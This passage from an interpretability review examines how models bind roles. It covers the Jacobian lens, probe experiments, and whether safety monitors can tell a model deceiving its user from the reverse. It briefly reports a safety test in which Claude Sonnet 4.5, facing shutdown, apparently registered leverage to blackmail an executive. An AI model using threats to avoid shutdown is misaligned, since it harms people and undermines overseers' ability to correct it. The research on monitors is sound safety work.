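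The edits show that both factors affect the answer, but not where the model multiplies them. Song and colleagues showed that the IDs at the two names are enough to recover the answer. They subtracted the reference's activation from the target's and checked the result against the left–right axis. But they specified which object was the target and which the reference, whereas the model has to get these roles from the question and use them to decide which position gets the positive sign.

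Editing both factors at once would be a useful next test. If the model multiplies role by place, swapping the location IDs should reverse the answer, and swapping the roles as well should restore it. Feng and Steinhardt saw a similar result in text, where swapping the binding IDs of both the names and the countries restored the original answers.

### From drawings to photographs

Song and colleagues tested whether the role direction from their drawings works on photographs. They added it at the target's name and subtracted it at the reference's, to strengthen the roles in the question. They chose the layer and the strength on drawings and didn't adjust them afterward. The table gives the share of role-reversal pairs that each model got right before and after this change. What'sUp here means the half of the benchmark that asks only about left, right, above and below.

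| Model | Input | What'sUp | COCO-Spatial | GQA-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Photograph | 70.6% → 73.9% | 87.7% → 91.1% | 90.9% → 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | Photograph | 96.1% → 96.6% | 93.9% → 94.8% | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| Pixtral | Photograph | 69.1% → 72.3% | 81.4% → 83.6% | 92.8% → 93.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Description | 52.2% → 54.9% | 45.1% → 48.0% | 49.8% → 49.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | Description | 78.7% → 80.9% | 82.0% → 89.4% | 71.8% → 83.1% |
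| Pixtral | Description | 57.8% → 65.7% | 68.4% → 71.7% | 53.4% → 59.8% |

The gains with photographs are at most 3.4 percentage points. The larger gains come from written descriptions, where the model gets no photograph. We should also expect some transfer, because the edit applies to the words of the question, which are much the same for a drawing and a photograph. The benefit is also not specific to roles. For Pixtral with descriptions of What'sUp scenes, the location-swap score rose from 54.7% to 64.1%, more than the role-reversal score did, although the roles stay the same in a location swap.

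Photographs are a harder test of the vision encoder's signal, since they are cluttered and their objects vary in size. Cui, Prakash and colleagues amplified the directions for spatial order in every image token of COCO photographs, without using the objects' locations. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. However, these figures use the amplification strength that worked best for each picture. With a single strength chosen on separate examples, the edit corrected between 22% and 38% of errors, depending on the model and the axis.

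Many of the mistakes models make on photographs may arise before they compare the objects. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3.2, Kang and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to come with wrong spatial IDs. A model with wrong spatial IDs would give the wrong answer even if it assigned the target and reference roles perfectly.

Results from drawings can also be misleading about the route information takes through a model. When Salazar and colleagues asked models where a single object was, the answer followed activations copied into the question's words 90% of the time on photographs but never on drawings. For questions about relations, information took the same route with both kinds of picture, which supports extending Song and colleagues' results for left and right to photographs.

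Above and below are less certain, because height in a photograph is also a clue to distance. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to treat the higher of two objects as the farther one. On one benchmark's depth questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 54.7% of the time when the farther object was higher in the picture and 32.6% when it was lower. In the models' representations, left and right formed stable opposite directions, but height and distance often overlapped. Kang and colleagues found that editing an object's height in LLaVA-1.5 also changed the model's answers about front and behind. Song and colleagues used flat drawings of shapes on a white background, so a vertical axis estimated from them could also affect judgments of distance in a photograph.

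## Do lists of a model's active concepts say who does what?

Song and colleagues could isolate the role direction because they already knew which object was the target and which was the reference. Someone who monitors a model often doesn't know which relation to look for, so a common starting point is a list of the concepts active inside it. The list can include concepts the input never mentions, like Texas in the attribution graph about Dallas. For "the doctor treated the nurse", it might contain "doctor", "nurse" and "treatment", but the same list would fit "the nurse treated the doctor".

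### Two ways a feature list can go wrong

Many methods for listing concepts assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ

Each vᵢ stands for one concept, and aᵢ is how active that concept is. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue that a catalog of features is incomplete without an account of how the network combines them into relations. In their example, one animal is perched on the other, and the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is on top.

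A network could preserve the order by transforming one vector before adding it:

r = x + My

Here x is the upper animal, y is the lower one, and M is a fixed matrix. Let the duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara (0, 1, 0, 0), and let M swap the first two numbers with the last two. The duck on the capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the capybara on the duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

An algorithm that searches many such activations for recurring directions would find four features instead of two, because each animal has one vector for being on top and another for being underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call this "feature multiplicity". If a researcher labels both duck features "duck", the list no longer shows which animal is on top. Labels such as "duck on top" would fix this in our example, but if the scene also contained a goose on a beaver, the list would show two animals on top and two underneath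 without pairing them. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same difficulty about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

Multiplicity could also make a feature a good predictor but a poor means of control. Suppose each token's vector contains its own content plus a transformed copy of the previous token's content. A probe for toxic language might detect the copy, while the model's next word depends more on the original. Removing the copy would then have little effect on that word, even though the probe was accurate.

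The opposite failure is "dark matter", information that the search misses. If a network multiplies vectors, as in Smolensky's tensor products, m concepts can produce m² combinations, and many may be too rare to find. Binding IDs could be even harder to find, because an ID only has to match its partner and differ from the others. It could therefore take an arbitrary value in each prompt, leaving no recurring direction to discover.

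Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and the worry about IDs now looks somewhat overstated. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over hundreds of samples, which would have failed if the IDs were random each time. A search can find IDs, but a researcher might still not recognize one as part of a relation, because it doesn't correspond to any concept in the text.

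### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a way to list concepts without training a new set of features. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates an activation into words that it disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand passages of text:

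J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and norm rescales the vector first. Averaging over many texts filters out how a concept is used in any one context. The result is a ranked list of tokens, each with its own direction in the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations produced by adding a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but it matters for multi-step reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider". Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50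 two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use.

They also use the lens to look for unspoken plans. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words including "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". This is useful evidence that the model had noticed the opportunity for blackmail. But the word "threatening" doesn't show whether the model was threatening the executive or the executive was threatening the model, and the emails support both readings. A reader has to work this out from the context, much as the reader of a heatmap has to get the layout from the underlying picture.

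Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present, but not how the model binds them. They think it plausible that the model organizes its workspace into relations and roles that the lens can't display, and they leave the question to future work.

### A test with doctors and nurses

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a safety monitor could tell a model's plan to deceive its user from a user's plan to deceive the model. The two plans involve the same concepts but should raise very different levels of concern. The test sentences are more ordinary and come in families of four, which vary whether a person is the agent (who acts) or the patient (who is acted on), and whether that person comes first or second. The question "Who treated someone?" follows the sentence, and the log-odds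 are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer".

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The model in this example tracks the roles, since the sign depends on the doctor's role, not the order of the names. The main set had 600 such families, which paired doctors with nurses, teachers with students, and drivers with passengers in four grammatical constructions. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions.

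Dawlah and colleagues trained probes to read the role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through each model. They split each activation into its J-space part, made from 16 word directions, and the remainder. They used a random 16-dimensional subspace as a control. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
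|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the J-space part leaves almost all the information about roles available. Probes that could multiply activation dimensions, as reading a tensor product might require, did no better on the J-space. For the two Gemma models, however, the J-space was only 1.6 percentage points behind the random subspace used as a control. The two are also not fully comparable, because the random subspace uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, while the J-space part uses whichever word directions fit each activation. The large gap between the J-space and the full stream is therefore better evidence than the small gap between the J-space and the control.

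The probes with near-perfect scores were tested on pairs of people they had seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every source, to about 28% for the full stream, so those probes had not found a general direction for "agent".

At the person's own token, probes on the full stream generalized weakly to new pairs, with accuracy between 59% and 64%, compared with 51% to 52% for the J-space. High accuracy was impossible at that token for many sentences because the models process text from left to right. The activation at "doctor", for example, is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer".

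### Pushing the role direction

A second experiment added a direction to the activations and measured whether it changed the bindings. Let the gap be the log-odds of the person's name when that person is the agent, minus the log-odds when that person is the patient. In the example about the doctor and the lawyer, the averages are 8.56 and −1.69, so the gap is 10.25. Dawlah and colleagues pushed each activation once toward "agent" and once toward "patient", and defined

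binding score = −½ · (change in gap after agent push + change in gap after patient push)

Suppose the log-odds are 8 for the agent and −2 for the patient, a gap of 10. If a push raises both by 1, the gap stays at 10 and the score is 0. If the agent push raises only the patient's value, to 0, and the patient push lowers only the agent's value, to 6, each push reduces the gap to 8 and the score is 2.

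On Gemma-3-12B, pushes in the two directions changed the answer by 0.94 and −0.99 log-odds, while a push in a random direction changed it by only −0.01. But the binding scores of all three models stayed within the range of the controls. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave an average score of −0.18, and a push in the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence gave −0.22. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the workspace can steer a model's answers about roles but doesn't contain the representation that assigns those roles.

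This conclusion depends heavily on the score. If the role were a direction whose effect was added to the answer, a push would raise the log-odds equally for agents and patients. The gap wouldn't change and the score would be zero, even though the direction represented the role. A score near zero therefore can't distinguish a workspace without roles from one that encodes them this way. The steering result is also ambiguous, because the direction came from the slope of one name's score minus the other's. Steering may have made the model more likely to say "doctor" without changing its representation of who gave the treatment.

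The edits may also have been too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the lens directions of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse. This changed the probability of the other person's name by less than half a percentage point in every model, when they had required five points. They edited one layer at one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' successful exchanges covered many layers and every token. Dawlah and colleagues accept that the failed check limits what they can conclude from the experiment, and propose calibrating the pushes against activations copied from the sentence with the opposite roles.

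### Damage in one model of three

The third experiment removed the ten most active lens directions at one token, then compared how much this damaged the model's ability to answer the role question and its ability to recall which of the two people matched a professional cue. The recall task also requires the model to name a person but doesn't depend on who did what. A margin is how strongly the model favors the right answer, and the binding-specific deficit is the share of the role margin lost minus the share of the recall margin lost.

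In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%. The deficit was 0.275, compared with 0.006 after removing random directions. Removing directions at the end of the sentence produced no deficit. Qwen showed almost no deficit at either token.

Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify. Its deficit at the person's token was 0.273, almost the same as the larger model's, while the deficit from random directions was 0.101. But its recall question failed a requirement that the two tasks be about equally difficult, so the comparison doesn't count as evidence for or against damage to binding. Overall, one model showed a clear effect, one did not, and Gemma-3-12B remains uncertain.

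Even the clear effect doesn't show that the removed directions contained the role. When the doctor is mentioned first, the text up to that token doesn't yet determine the doctor's role. Removing the directions might instead destroy information that the model uses later, when it processes the verb and computes who did what.

Dawlah and colleagues repeated the removal on Gemma-3-27B-IT with a second lens, the R-lens, and obtained a similar deficit of 0.280. They describe this lens in two incompatible ways. In the introduction they call it a J-lens with a modified backward pass, but in the related work section they call it a lens that indexes directions by relation and reveals relational structures. If the second description were right, the R-lens would be the obvious tool for finding roles.

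The original post supports only the first description. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, present the R-lens as a drop-in replacement for the J-lens that differs only in how it computes the slopes, and the release notes, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, likewise state that only the gradients differ. The R-lens uses rules from LRP, including the equal split between the two factors of a product, to reduce the errors that build up over many layers. Its output is still a ranked list of tokens. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did so at layer 14. The similar deficit therefore suggests that the result doesn't depend on how the slopes were computed, but it isn't a test of a lens for relations.

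### Was there a reason to store the roles?

Whether a concept enters the J-space depends on how the model will need to use it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage after two questions. When they asked for the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" didn't appear, although the model correctly supplied an adjective.

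In Dawlah and colleagues' prompts, the question about roles comes after the sentence, so nothing up to the tokens they examined indicated that the model would have to name the agent. Asking the question first would be a fairer test of whether roles can enter the workspace. The task may also not need the workspace, since Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the J-space hardly affected a model's ability to extract an answer from a passage. A plan to deceive someone may involve several steps of reasoning, and nobody has tested whether roles enter the J-space in such cases.

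The J-space may also leave out part of the workspace. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the J-space is only meant to approximate the space in which the model thinks. The lens has only one direction per token at each layer. If a model used a transformed vector for a doctor who is being treated, like My for the lower animal, the lens could miss it.

Despite these limits, the result is a problem for a monitor that relies on the current lens. In the sentences tested, the probes could recover who did what from the rest of the residual stream but hardly at all from the J-space. This is enough evidence to advise against inferring roles from a list of lens words, but not to conclude that a model's workspace never contains information about roles.

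### Reading out whole statements

Propositional probes return statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) instead of separate words. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built them on binding IDs. One set of probes finds the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text. A second step assigns each attribute to the name whose binding information is most similar to its own.

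To find the part of an activation that holds this information, Feng and colleagues used prompts about two people and two countries. They moved the two people's IDs to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then disturbed the names by a vector x and the countries by a vector y, in opposite directions for the two pairs. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, the binding matrix is

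H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

It measures how much the two disturbances together restore the binding. Unlike the cross derivative in Integrated Jacobians, which is between an image and a caption, this one is between internal activations from which the binding has been removed.

The 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap two people's countries in the model's answers without changing the names or countries themselves. This also worked with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed the matrix from prompts with two. The probes therefore rely on information that the model uses.

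Feng and colleagues tested the probes on Tulu-2-13B, a language model based on Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favorite food of two people, six facts in all. The researchers trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Overlap is the number of correctly predicted statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and predicted sets combined.

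| | Templates | Stories | Spanish stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts right, probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| All six facts right, asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Overlap, probes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, asking the model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Overlap, probes with a random binding subspace | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last row shows how much the score depends on the binding step. If the probes find all six attributes but assign half of them to the wrong person, three of nine different statements are correct, which gives 0.33. On the Spanish stories, many errors came from recognizing the words. The food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of those stories.

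The probes are most useful when a model's answers are unreliable. When the model was told to "Always answer the opposite", asking it questions recovered all six facts from only 7% of the templates, while the probes still recovered them from 98%. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. Asking it then gave an overlap of 0, while the probes reached 0.68 but got all six facts right only 9% of the time.

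In a separate test, texts gave the genders and occupations of two people, in pairings that either followed or contradicted stereotypes. The propositional probes were less biased than the model's answers but still showed some bias. Dai and colleagues later used their grid of entity and relation numbers on the same test. Their method did better than the propositional probes, identifying the right person 95% of the time when the pairing followed the stereotype and 94% when it didn't.

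Feng and colleagues had to give their propositional probes four categories in advance, with between 14 and 60 possible values each, and three relations. Each relation has its own category of attribute, so the probes don't have to detect the relation. If they find a country, the statement must be LivesIn. They couldn't distinguish a person's birthplace from their current country, as Dai and colleagues' text about Sean and Jose would require. Texts with more people are also a problem, because with three people the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

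To build the probes, Feng and colleagues used an attribution method similar to Grad-CAM, which helped locate the layers and tokens where the model stored each name or attribute. The bindings between names and attributes had to come from the second step.

That step doesn't identify roles either. The similarity between two activations is the same in both directions, so it could link "dog" and "man" without showing which one bit the other. This problem doesn't arise with people and countries, because only the person can live in the country. Feng and colleagues leave role binding to future work. To tell Deceives(model, user) from Deceives(user, model), the probes would need a separate measure for each role, such as one linking the verb to its agent and another linking it to its patient.
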